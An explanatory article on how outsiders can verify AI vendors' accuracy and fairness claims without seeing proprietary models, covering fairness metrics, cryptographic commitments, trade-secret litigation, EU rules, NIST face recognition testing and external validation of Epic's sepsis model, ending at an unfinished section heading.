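# Checking AI vendors' safety and fairness claims without disclosing proprietary methods

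## What does a vendor claim about its AI, and what has to be checked?

AI vendors, the companies that build or sell AI systems, publish claims about their systems, such as how often a system errs or whether it treats men and women equally. Many vendors keep the model, its training data and its code secret, so a customer, a regulator or a rejected job applicant cannot repeat the measurements behind those claims. Several methods, ranging from testing the product from outside to cryptographic proofs, let an outsider check a claim while keeping this information secret. They differ in what they verify and in whom the outsider still has to trust.

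Take an invented vendor that sells a résumé screener, a program that reads job applications and decides which ones go forward to a recruiter. The vendor says that the screener wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, men and women alike. Someone then runs a test in which 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of each are qualified for the job. The results come out like this:

| | Men | Women |
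|---|---|---|
| Qualified, advanced | 380 | 368 |
| Qualified, rejected | 20 | 32 |
| Unqualified, advanced | 20 | 12 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 580 | 588 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The vendor's claim is about the false rejection rate, the share of qualified people whom the system wrongly turns down. For men that is 20 out of 400, or 5%. For women it is 32 out of 400, or 8%. So the claim holds for men and fails for women: in this test a qualified woman was 1.6 times as likely as a qualified man to lose her chance through the tool's mistake. (A gap of 12 people could be partly luck, which is a matter of sample size and belongs with outside testing.)

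The same table also gives the selection rate, the share of all applicants whom the tool advances. The tool advanced 400 of the 1,000 men (40%) and 380 of the 1,000 women (38%). The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Here it is 38/40, or 0.95, a figure that a vendor that wanted to look good would publish.

### Equal selection or equal errors?

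The screener does well by the best-known American test, the "four-fifths rule". The rule comes from hiring guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, adopted with three other federal agencies in 1978. Enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages one group more than another (EEOC, 1978). The screener's impact ratio of 0.95 is far above the 0.8 threshold. The guidelines treat that threshold as a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

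The rule's legal status is uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. It also describes the guidelines as "still in effect today" and allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), noted that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face liability for unequal effects. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave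 other agencies' use of the guidelines unaffected. The impact ratio remains a usable measure whatever happens to the rule.

The four-fifths rule, though, only compares the share of each group that the tool advances, regardless of who was qualified. It tests for roughly equal selection rates, which is one idea of equal treatment. Another is equal error rates, which requires the tool to turn down the same share of qualified people in each group and, on a stricter version, to let through the same share of unqualified people as well. The screener comes close to equal selection rates but fails both requirements for equal error rates. It turned down a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, and it let through 20 of 600 unqualified men (3.3%) but only 12 of 600 unqualified women (2%).

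A little algebra shows how far apart the two ideas can drift. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *f* the false rejection rate, and *a* the share of unqualified people whom the tool advances. Then

selection rate = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

For the men this gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.033, or 0.40, and for the women 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.38. Many combinations of *f* and *a* produce the same total, so the selection rate alone doesn't determine the error rates. Suppose the tool had rejected 76 qualified women and advanced no unqualified ones. Its false rejection rate for women would be 19%, almost four times the men's, yet 324 women would go forward and the impact ratio would be 0.81, which still passes. In a more extreme case, a tool that rejected all 400 qualified women and advanced 400 unqualified ones would have a perfect impact ratio of 1.

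A tool with equal error rates can also fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose the men stay the same, but only 300 of the 1,000 women are qualified, and the tool has the same error rates for both sexes. It now advances 285 qualified women and about 23 unqualified ones, 308 in all, and the impact ratio drops to 0.77, below four-fifths. Whenever *f* and *a* are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in *q* multiplied by (1 − *f* − *a*). That product is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or if the tool advances qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless as a screener.

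A vendor cannot in general equalize both selection rates and false rejection rates across groups, and there are decent reasons for wanting either. A qualified applicant presumably cares most about the false rejection rate. But nobody can compute that rate without first deciding who is qualified, and that decision may carry the bias the test is meant to find. Selection rates require only a count of who applied and who went forward. It seems fair to let a vendor choose, provided it says which measure it chose and reports it for each group. The claim "Our screener treats men and women equally" is true of this product by one measure and false by the other, so nobody can check it until the vendor names the measure.

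### Four things to check

Suppose the vendor now states the claim properly, as a false rejection rate of 5% for men and 5% for women. An outsider still has to check whether the test data suit the claim, whether the vendor computed the measure correctly, whether it reported the results in full, and whether the system it tested is the one in use. All four checks are necessary because a claim can pass any three and fail the fourth.

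Vendors can most easily make honest mistakes in their choice of test data. A vendor might test on résumés from software engineers and sell the tool to a hospital that hires nurses. Defining "qualified" is a subtler problem. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct, which is abstract and cannot be measured directly (such as intelligence). High accuracy at arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent. Being qualified for a job looks much more like a construct. If the vendor's test set marks as "qualified" everyone a recruiter once invited to interview, then the 5% measures disagreement with past recruiters, and a tool that copied their prejudices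 would score very well.

A vendor can get the measure wrong just by choosing the wrong denominator. The tool rejected 620 women in the test, 32 of whom were qualified. Dividing 32 by the 400 qualified women gives the correct rate, 8%. Dividing it by the 620 rejected women gives 5.2%, which a brochure can round to the advertised 5%. One wrong line of code can cause this error, and an outsider who sees only the final percentage can't detect it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more serious problem, that a dishonest vendor can invent the outputs or the totals. zkSNARKs are a type of cryptographic proof.

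A number can also be calculated correctly but come from a different comparison than the one in the headline. The *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026), which re-examined a test of AI systems that handle medical images and text, sorted headline claims into four classes: retained, restricted, unverifiable and withdrawn. A claim was withdrawn when the condition, input or measurement actually used did not match the reported contrast. This applied even if the claim had a small p-value (the usual sign of a statistically significant result), because statistical significance does not show that the right thing was measured. The distinction is useful, but the author made these classifications without independent replication, so the audit itself also needs checking.

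Vendors can also report results selectively. The screener's vendor could pool the sexes and publish a single false rejection rate of 6.5% (52 out of 800), which is accurate but hides the gap between them. South and colleagues give the real example of facial recognition, where one overall accuracy figure can hide much better performance on white and male faces. The vendor could instead run the test on ten sets of résumés and publish only the most favorable result. Sometimes a claim simply omits information needed to check it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited published claims about language models that developers had shrunk to make them cheaper to run. Of 16 eligible claims, 5 could not be assessed numerically. One concerned a quantity that the audit's method could not score, and the other 4 lacked a sample size, lacked a baseline, or gave their figures only in a chart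 from which the values could not be extracted. Two of those 4 were among the most-cited results in the field. They may well be true, as the paper notes, but outsiders cannot check them.

A full report arguably includes the circumstances of the test as well as its numbers. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that non-technical details of context and design, such as conflicts of interest, shape an evaluation's results. It matters to a reader of the 5% figure whether the tester was the vendor, a contractor hoping for repeat business, or someone with no ties to the vendor.

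Even a sound, complete and honest test applies only to the system that was tested. If the vendor tests the screener in March and retrains it in June, the 5% figure describes only the old version. South and colleagues note that a better model may cost more to run, which also gives a vendor a reason to advertise the results of one model and deliberately serve customers another. Such a switch is especially hard to catch in a résumé screener because, as they also note, these tools often have no public interface through which outsiders could rerun a test.

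### Hashes and commitments

An outsider who is not allowed to see the model can hardly check whether the version in use is the one that was tested. A hash, a standard tool from cryptography, partly solves this problem.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a public formula that produces a string of the same length for a file of any size. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string is 64 characters long, even for a model with billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Anyone who runs the formula on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. It is practically impossible to work backwards from the string to an unknown model, or to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

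The screener's vendor can therefore publish the hash of its model alongside the 5% result without revealing anything useful about how the model works. An inspector who later gains access to the vendor's servers can hash the model found there and compare the two hashes. If they match, the file is identical to the one the vendor originally hashed.

A plain hash doesn't protect a secret that is easy to guess. For example, a vendor may want to fix in advance the score below which the screener rejects an applicant, without revealing that score. If it is a whole number from 0 to 100, a competitor can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the vendor attaches a long random number to the secret before hashing and keeps that number private too. The published string is then called a commitment. Nobody can read the secret from it, and the vendor cannot later substitute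 a different secret. To open the commitment, the vendor gives the secret and the random number to a recipient, who hashes the two together and compares the result with the published string. The recipient can be a single auditor under a duty of confidentiality, so the secret need not become public.

Vendors can commit to test sets and lists of planned tests as well as models. If a vendor commits to the test set before the test, it can't secretly drop résumés that give bad results. Committing to a list of planned tests makes it harder to run ten tests and report only one. However, a vendor could still commit to ten different lists and open only the one that makes it look best, unless somebody keeps count of the commitments.

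The hash also has to cover everything that affects the decision, including the rejection score and the code that turns a résumé into numbers. If it covers only the model's parameters, the vendor can raise the rejection score from 50 to 60 after the test, turn down many more qualified people, and still show a matching hash. Any change to what the hash covers breaks the match, even a harmless bug fix, so a vendor that updates its product weekly will need either weekly tests or an argument for why the old result still applies.

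A hash also doesn't show that a model is good. A vendor can hash a bad model and publish the hash beside an invented error rate. Something else has to link the hash to the test result, such as an auditor who ran the test on the hashed file or, as South and colleagues propose, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

### How many published claims can an outsider check?

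On the evidence so far, readers can directly verify few of the claims AI developers publish. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) assessed whether a reader could validate 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released alongside each claim. The study scored the claims on a six-field rubric for judging whether somebody else could reproduce them. Only 21%, about 13 of the 61, were directly verifiable.

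The most common failures were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and missing access to the context of the evaluation. The vendor's original claim about its screener has all three problems. "Qualified" could mean that an applicant meets the listed requirements for the job, or that a recruiter once picked that applicant for an interview. The vendor did not state how many applicants it tested or what rejection score it used, and it keeps the test résumés on its own servers. Better writing would fix the first two problems at almost no commercial cost, but the vendor may have a legitimate reason to restrict access, such as protecting a trade secret or the applicants' privacy.

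A second study used a different measure and got a higher figure. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They came from 68 model cards, the fact sheets that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and from 24 reports of HELM, a public benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

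The gap between 21% and 38% probably means little, because good support is a lower bar than direct verifiability and the two studies used different kinds of documents. Chaudhury also presents the audit of 61 claims as a proof of concept, so its exact percentage matters less than its list of failures. A claim with a low score may still be true, because both studies measured what a reader can establish from published documents. A vendor whose documents give little detail may have done careful work.

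Neither study was about hiring software. The documents they sampled mostly describe general-purpose models, many of which outsiders can at least try themselves. The share of checkable claims could well be even lower for a hiring screener that runs only inside employers' systems.

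## What may a vendor keep secret, and who can make it show more?

A vendor can keep its model secret without anyone's permission. Unlike a patent, a trade secret requires no application or registration, and the law protects it for as long as it meets the legal definition. A 2016 EU directive, quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions: the information is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

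American definitions differ more in wording than in substance. According to the Texas Attorney General, Texas courts use an older definition that covers any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who lack it. The résumé screener's code, parameters and rejection score would probably qualify under either definition.

A disappointing error rate, such as an 8% false rejection rate for women, is a harder case, but it fits the Texas definition of a trade secret badly. Its secrecy may have commercial value, as a vendor could argue, because customers would leave if they knew the rate. That value comes from customers' ignorance, though, not competitors'. The vendor also can't make something a trade secret just by calling it one. The Texas Attorney General has explained that when a vendor's documents are in a public body's files,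 Texas law protects them as trade secrets only on the basis of specific factual evidence.

### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors say secrecy protects their systems from being copied, gamed or attacked, and keeps training data private. Each reason can justify withholding some details, but none justifies withholding overall error rates.

Vendors' main commercial worry is copying. Mark Perlin, co-founder of the DNA software company Cybergenetics, told a New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the company's code would be valuable to them. That is a reason to withhold code and parameters. Knowing that a résumé screener wrongly rejected 32 of 400 qualified women does not help a competitor build one. But a competitor could train an imitation on a million résumés paired with the screener's scores, so a vendor can reasonably limit how many individual outputs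 it hands over.

Gaming means that people change the system's inputs without changing what it is supposed to measure. If applicants learn that the screener rewards the word "spearheaded", they will add it whether or not it describes their work. The vendor therefore has a reason to hide such features, as well as test cases that it plans to reuse. The argument is much weaker for real qualifications, since a nurse who obtains a licence because the screener checks for one does gain the qualification.

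Security can justify withholding part of a test report. An attacker who has a model's parameters can search them for inputs that fool it, and a report that describes an unrepaired weakness is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it. The vendor can leave out those details, at least until it has fixed the problem, and still publish how often the test attacks worked.

Aggregate figures rarely compromise the privacy of the people in the data, unless a group is so small that an error rate reveals what happened to one person. Individual records can identify people, but some checks need them. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, a court-appointed expert thought that a woman could verify her credit score only with a list of scores from the six months before and after it, which would have included other people's data.

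### What have courts done?

American courts have disagreed about how much secrecy a person must accept when a program's output is used against them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of committing new crimes. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge a calculation he could not see.

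The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), disagreed. Loomis had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as earlier arrests, and he could correct those answers or argue that other evidence contradicted the score. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. All seven justices upheld the use of COMPAS, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reported. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

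The Wisconsin court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report must also warn the judge that the developer has invoked secrecy, that some studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders, and that nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. These warnings seem a weak remedy, because the judge learns what information is missing but still doesn't get it. The two sides could not agree on whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared each offender with others of the same sex, and the court approved the use of gender without settling the point. But the state could have done the missing validation study without Northpointe's secrets, by comparing past scores with later arrests.

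Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district rated them partly by scores that the software company SAS calculated from students' test results. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS did not show its code to the district or the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert had much more access than they did but could not reproduce the scores either. Because the system compared teachers with one another, correcting one score could change everyone else's.

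In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed but did not issue a final judgment on it. When a public agency bases employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the judge wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." SAS, the vendor, could therefore keep its code secret but might lose the district as a customer. The surviving claim concerned only whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The teachers lost a separate argument that the scores measured good teaching poorly, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

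Both cases rested on due process, which binds public bodies. An applicant rejected by a private hospital that used a screener therefore can't rely on due process.

A New Jersey appeals court went further and ordered access to the code itself. Prosecutors in a murder case had used Cybergenetics' program, TrueAllele, to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele analyses DNA mixtures that are too small or complex for traditional methods. It produces a likelihood ratio, which compares the hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the sample with the hypothesis that an unrelated person did. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before the judge decided whether the method was reliable enough to use as evidence.

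The company answered that validation studies had already shown the program to work. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division counted 36 such studies, seven of them published in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those seven. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, pointed out that the version used in the case was newer than every study the company had cited. The judges also had a cautionary example in FST, a similar program from New York City's medical examiner. It had passed several validation studies before a code review showed that it dropped some DNA data from the calculation without notifying the user.

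One of the court's reasons was that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A laboratory can check a breathalyzer against a blood sample, but it has no equivalent check for TrueAllele's results. A résumé screener is easier to check once somebody has decided who is qualified, so the case for opening its code is weaker. There is still a case for it, because New Jersey's highest court had earlier ordered a review of a breathalyzer's code, and the review found significant errors.

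*Pickett* is also an outlier, since by the court's own count eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. Some of the case's background facts are disputed too. STRmix (2021), the maker of a competing program, objected that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its product.

### How does a protective order work?

The New Jersey judges did not want the code published. They wanted the defence to see it under a protective order, a court order that lets named people examine confidential material for one case only. Going by *Pickett*, the process runs roughly as follows:

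1. The defence specifies what it needs and why, usually with an expert's statement. Pickett's lawyers asked for the code and for records of testing, bugs and changes.
2. The vendor explains what is secret and what harm a leak would do, and the judge decides whether the need is real and whether an order can protect the secret.
3. The judge sets the terms. Pickett's side proposed to exclude anyone with an interest in competing software, and to let its expert study the code on a stand-alone computer from the company, run the necessary software and copy relevant lines into a report.
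4. The expert examines the code, the lawyers file anything confidential under seal, and the defence can use the findings to question the vendor's witness.
5. The judge rules on the evidence. Anyone who leaks the material risks penalties, including for contempt of court.

Most disputes are over the terms of inspection. Cybergenetics had offered an inspection under a non-disclosure agreement, with video surveillance, handwritten notes only and an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for a breach. Perlin himself estimated that a person would need about eight and a half years to read the 170,000 lines of code. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division concluded that such conditions would impede meaningful review. It noted that patent cases in Northern California often involve enormous commercial stakes, yet a model order for those cases contains no financial penalty and lets experts print parts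 of the code.

A judge can also review the material privately, decide which parts are really secret and which matter to the case, and then pass all, some or none of it to the other side. This protects the secret better, but the review excludes the side with the strongest motive to find a mistake. It could work well for a narrow question, such as whether the screener's rejection score was 50 or 60, but badly for 170,000 lines of mathematical code unless the judge appoints an expert.

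The public usually learns the outcome and the judge's reasons, perhaps with passages blacked out. If an expert finds nothing wrong, outsiders cannot tell how hard the expert looked. They learn more when a court describes the errors in its opinion, as happened with the breathalyzer, or unseals the code. A federal judge unsealed FST's code after the news organisation ProPublica asked for its release.

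### What can Europeans demand?

EU law gives some individuals a right to an explanation even if they aren't facing a criminal charge or suing a public body. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet sent information suggesting she had very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more.

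The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company had actually applied to her data. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, since most people would learn little from a complex formula. The company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If a company believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

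A company can therefore no longer be the final judge of its own claim to secrecy. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, predicted that the ruling would create uncertainty about when and how companies should submit their secrets, and more work for the authorities. The right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A woman whom the screener rejected without human involvement could learn from the explanation why it rejected her, but not whether it wrongly rejects 5% or 8% of qualified women.

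Regulators can demand the material behind such a figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, in the version in force since July 27, 2026, the EU's AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to give the supervising authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their work. An authority could recalculate the screener's error rates from its test set. It can obtain source code only by a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and if tests and audits based on the vendor's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The authority must keep what it obtains confidential, so the public would presumably learn its conclusion and little of the evidence.

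Hiring software counts as high-risk, but the National Law Review reports that the high-risk requirements for it have been postponed until December 2, 2027. Until then, an authority has little to check the software against.

According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the EU's AI Office generally supervises an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. If the screener's vendor built its product on another company's language model, a national authority would normally be responsible. If that authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported on draft rules that would also let the Commission inspect general-purpose models directly, including their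 source code and parameters.

### Should high-stakes systems be secret at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not rely on black boxes for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, works equally well. In Rudin's best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS did. A defendant could check such a prediction by hand in a minute. If simple models usually do this well, the public does not benefit from letting vendors keep their models secret.

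The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues more narrowly that courts in criminal trials should not let vendors withhold relevant evidence from the defence by claiming it is a trade secret. The accused is not a business competitor, Wexler reasons, and a protective order already deals with the risk of a leak. This argument does not require vendors to publish their code. The court in *Pickett* reasoned in much the same way.

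Vendors reply that few companies would pay to develop a tool that anyone could copy the day it was released. They can add that Rudin's example uses a small table of facts about each person, while résumés are free text and DNA mixtures are noisy, so a simple model may do worse on those. They also argue that testing is a better check than reading code. New Jersey's prosecutors pointed out that the professional guidelines for DNA software call for testing rather than code review, and that testing had first revealed the errors in STRmix.

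This reply is fairly strong against compulsory publication, at least where no simple model performs as well, but much weaker against confidential inspection. New Jersey's attorney general, who opposed the order in *Pickett*, conceded that disclosure to the defence would not harm the prosecution. The argument from testing also depends on who does the testing, and it is weaker coming from a company whose co-founder helped write six of its seven published studies.

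## What can be learned by testing the product from outside?

An outsider can measure how often a system errs without seeing how it works. The tester needs black-box access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see only the outputs, and a set of inputs whose correct answers are known. With this access, a tester could run the résumé screener on 400 qualified men and 400 qualified women and count how many of each it rejects.

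The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition software in much this way. Some of it does one-to-one verification, deciding whether two photos show the same person, for example at a passport gate. Some does one-to-many identification, searching a collection such as a police database for the person in a new photo.

### How does NIST test software it cannot read?

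Before testing, a developer signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which bars anonymous entries and states that NIST will publish all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, so it can't wait to see its score and then hide a bad one.

The developer encrypts and signs its software and sends it to NIST as a compiled library, machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. NIST agrees to protect the library as proprietary information, use it only for the test, and not share it without permission.

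The library has to work with a standard interface, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka describe in *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (2023). NIST's program gives the library a photo and gets back a template, a block of data that represents the face in a format the developer chooses. The program then gives the library two templates and gets back a similarity score. NIST doesn't need to know what a template contains or how the library calculates the score.

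The developer cannot see the test images before or during the test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) sets out other safeguards. NIST provides no training images, and the software must not adapt to the photos it receives or contact a server. If NIST catches the software trying to connect, it stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports. NIST also runs the software on a few validation images to confirm that it gives the same outputs as on the developer's own computers.

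Developers can normally submit software to NIST only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune it to the test data. Developers can learn a little about the secret test photos even from a published score. A developer that could submit a hundred slightly different versions and keep the best would partly be choosing the one that happened to do well on NIST's photos.

NIST has since renamed the program but states that the submission procedures remain unchanged. Outsiders still have to trust the agency to keep the images secret and report honestly, though it has no face recognition product to sell. They also can't assume that the results apply to what a customer buys, because the agreement allows developers to submit software that is not in production or on sale. Nor do the results establish whether the tested version is the one in use.

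### What has NIST found?

Face recognition software makes a false match when it links photos of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to link two photos of the same person. The software counts two photos as a match when their similarity score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false non-matches but more false matches, so a developer could improve either error rate by worsening the other.

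NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold so that all of them have the same overall false match rate. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, its table of false matches by group uses an overall rate of 3 in 100,000 comparisons. The software compares photos of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST then reports how much the false match rate varies across five regions, five age groups and both sexes.

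NIST published the first large results in December 2019, after testing nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers on 18.27 million photos of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms varied widely in accuracy between demographic groups. Before then, only a few studies had examined such differences in one-to-one matching, and none had in one-to-many searches.

*The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, interpreted the same data more favorably. It argued that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences between groups, and noted that NIST accepts software from vendors and laboratories around the world. Both interpretations can be right, since one covers most of the algorithms and the other only the best. A buyer needs the results for a specific product, which is a good reason for NIST to publish them by name.

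People also disagree about how much the gaps matter. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the false match rate is often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, but that the absolute differences are often below one percentage point.

But even a low false match rate can produce frequent errors when software searches a large collection. The identity-verification company Verihubs quotes an extreme example from a 2022 NIST report. At a threshold that gave Polish men aged 35 to 50 a false match rate of 1 in 25,000, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was roughly 1 in 35. If the software compares a new photo with photos of 100 other people from the same group, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.4% for the men and 94% for the women. NIST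 cautions that some one-to-many algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so they need their own tests.

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that different algorithms now led the benchmarks but that performance still differed between demographic groups. A month earlier, in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (2026), Singal wrote that the leading algorithms were converging on the established benchmarks, which shifts competition towards demographic performance and difficult photos. In October NIST began requiring new entrants to the one-to-many test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). That should keep some of the weakest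 algorithms out of future comparisons.

*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the company Fime and academic partners which found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias. Even two of the measures in NIST's own table can disagree about which algorithm is fairer. For example, algorithm A might make 1 false match per 100,000 comparisons in one group and 10 in each of four others, while algorithm B makes 2 in each of four groups and 10 in the fifth. B looks fairer when the worst rate is compared with the best, because the ratio is 5 for B and 10 for A. But A looks fairer when the worst rate is compared with the average, because the ratio is 1.2 for A and 2.8 for B.

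The test photos also limit the results. NIST compares portraits with airport immigration photos to measure false non-matches by region of birth, and it warns that bad lighting or a badly placed camera can create a gap between groups. A shop that points a cheap camera at its entrance may get quite different error rates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, depending on conditions. It says accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when software identifies people in surveillance images.

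### What did hospitals find when they tested a product they used?

Developers volunteer for NIST's test, but a customer can test a product without the vendor's help if it can compare the product's outputs with what later happened. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, had supplied the model to hundreds of American hospitals while keeping it proprietary.

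*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with records of who developed sepsis. The model had calculated the scores every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations (7%). The comparison did not require knowing how the model produced its scores.

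Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

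Most of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not clinically meaningful. An outsider who only repeated Epic's calculation, using the same definition, could have confirmed the higher figure.

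Epic disputed the findings (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A later study of nine hospitals found that performance varied between hospitals, as the university described in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic released a revised model in 2022. The Michigan study can't have been the original reason for it, since Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that work had begun in February 2021, before the study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022).

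Epic's revised sepsis model did better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. Epic's own figures for the revised model were 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers also found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked differences in how common sepsis was.

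These results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice because the model is unreliable for them. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Every site had also adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the study does not show how well the model works without that adjustment. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

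The choice of measure also affects the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

Customers may keep using a product after an outside test shows that it works badly. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. More than 100 organizations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

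### How many people does a test need?

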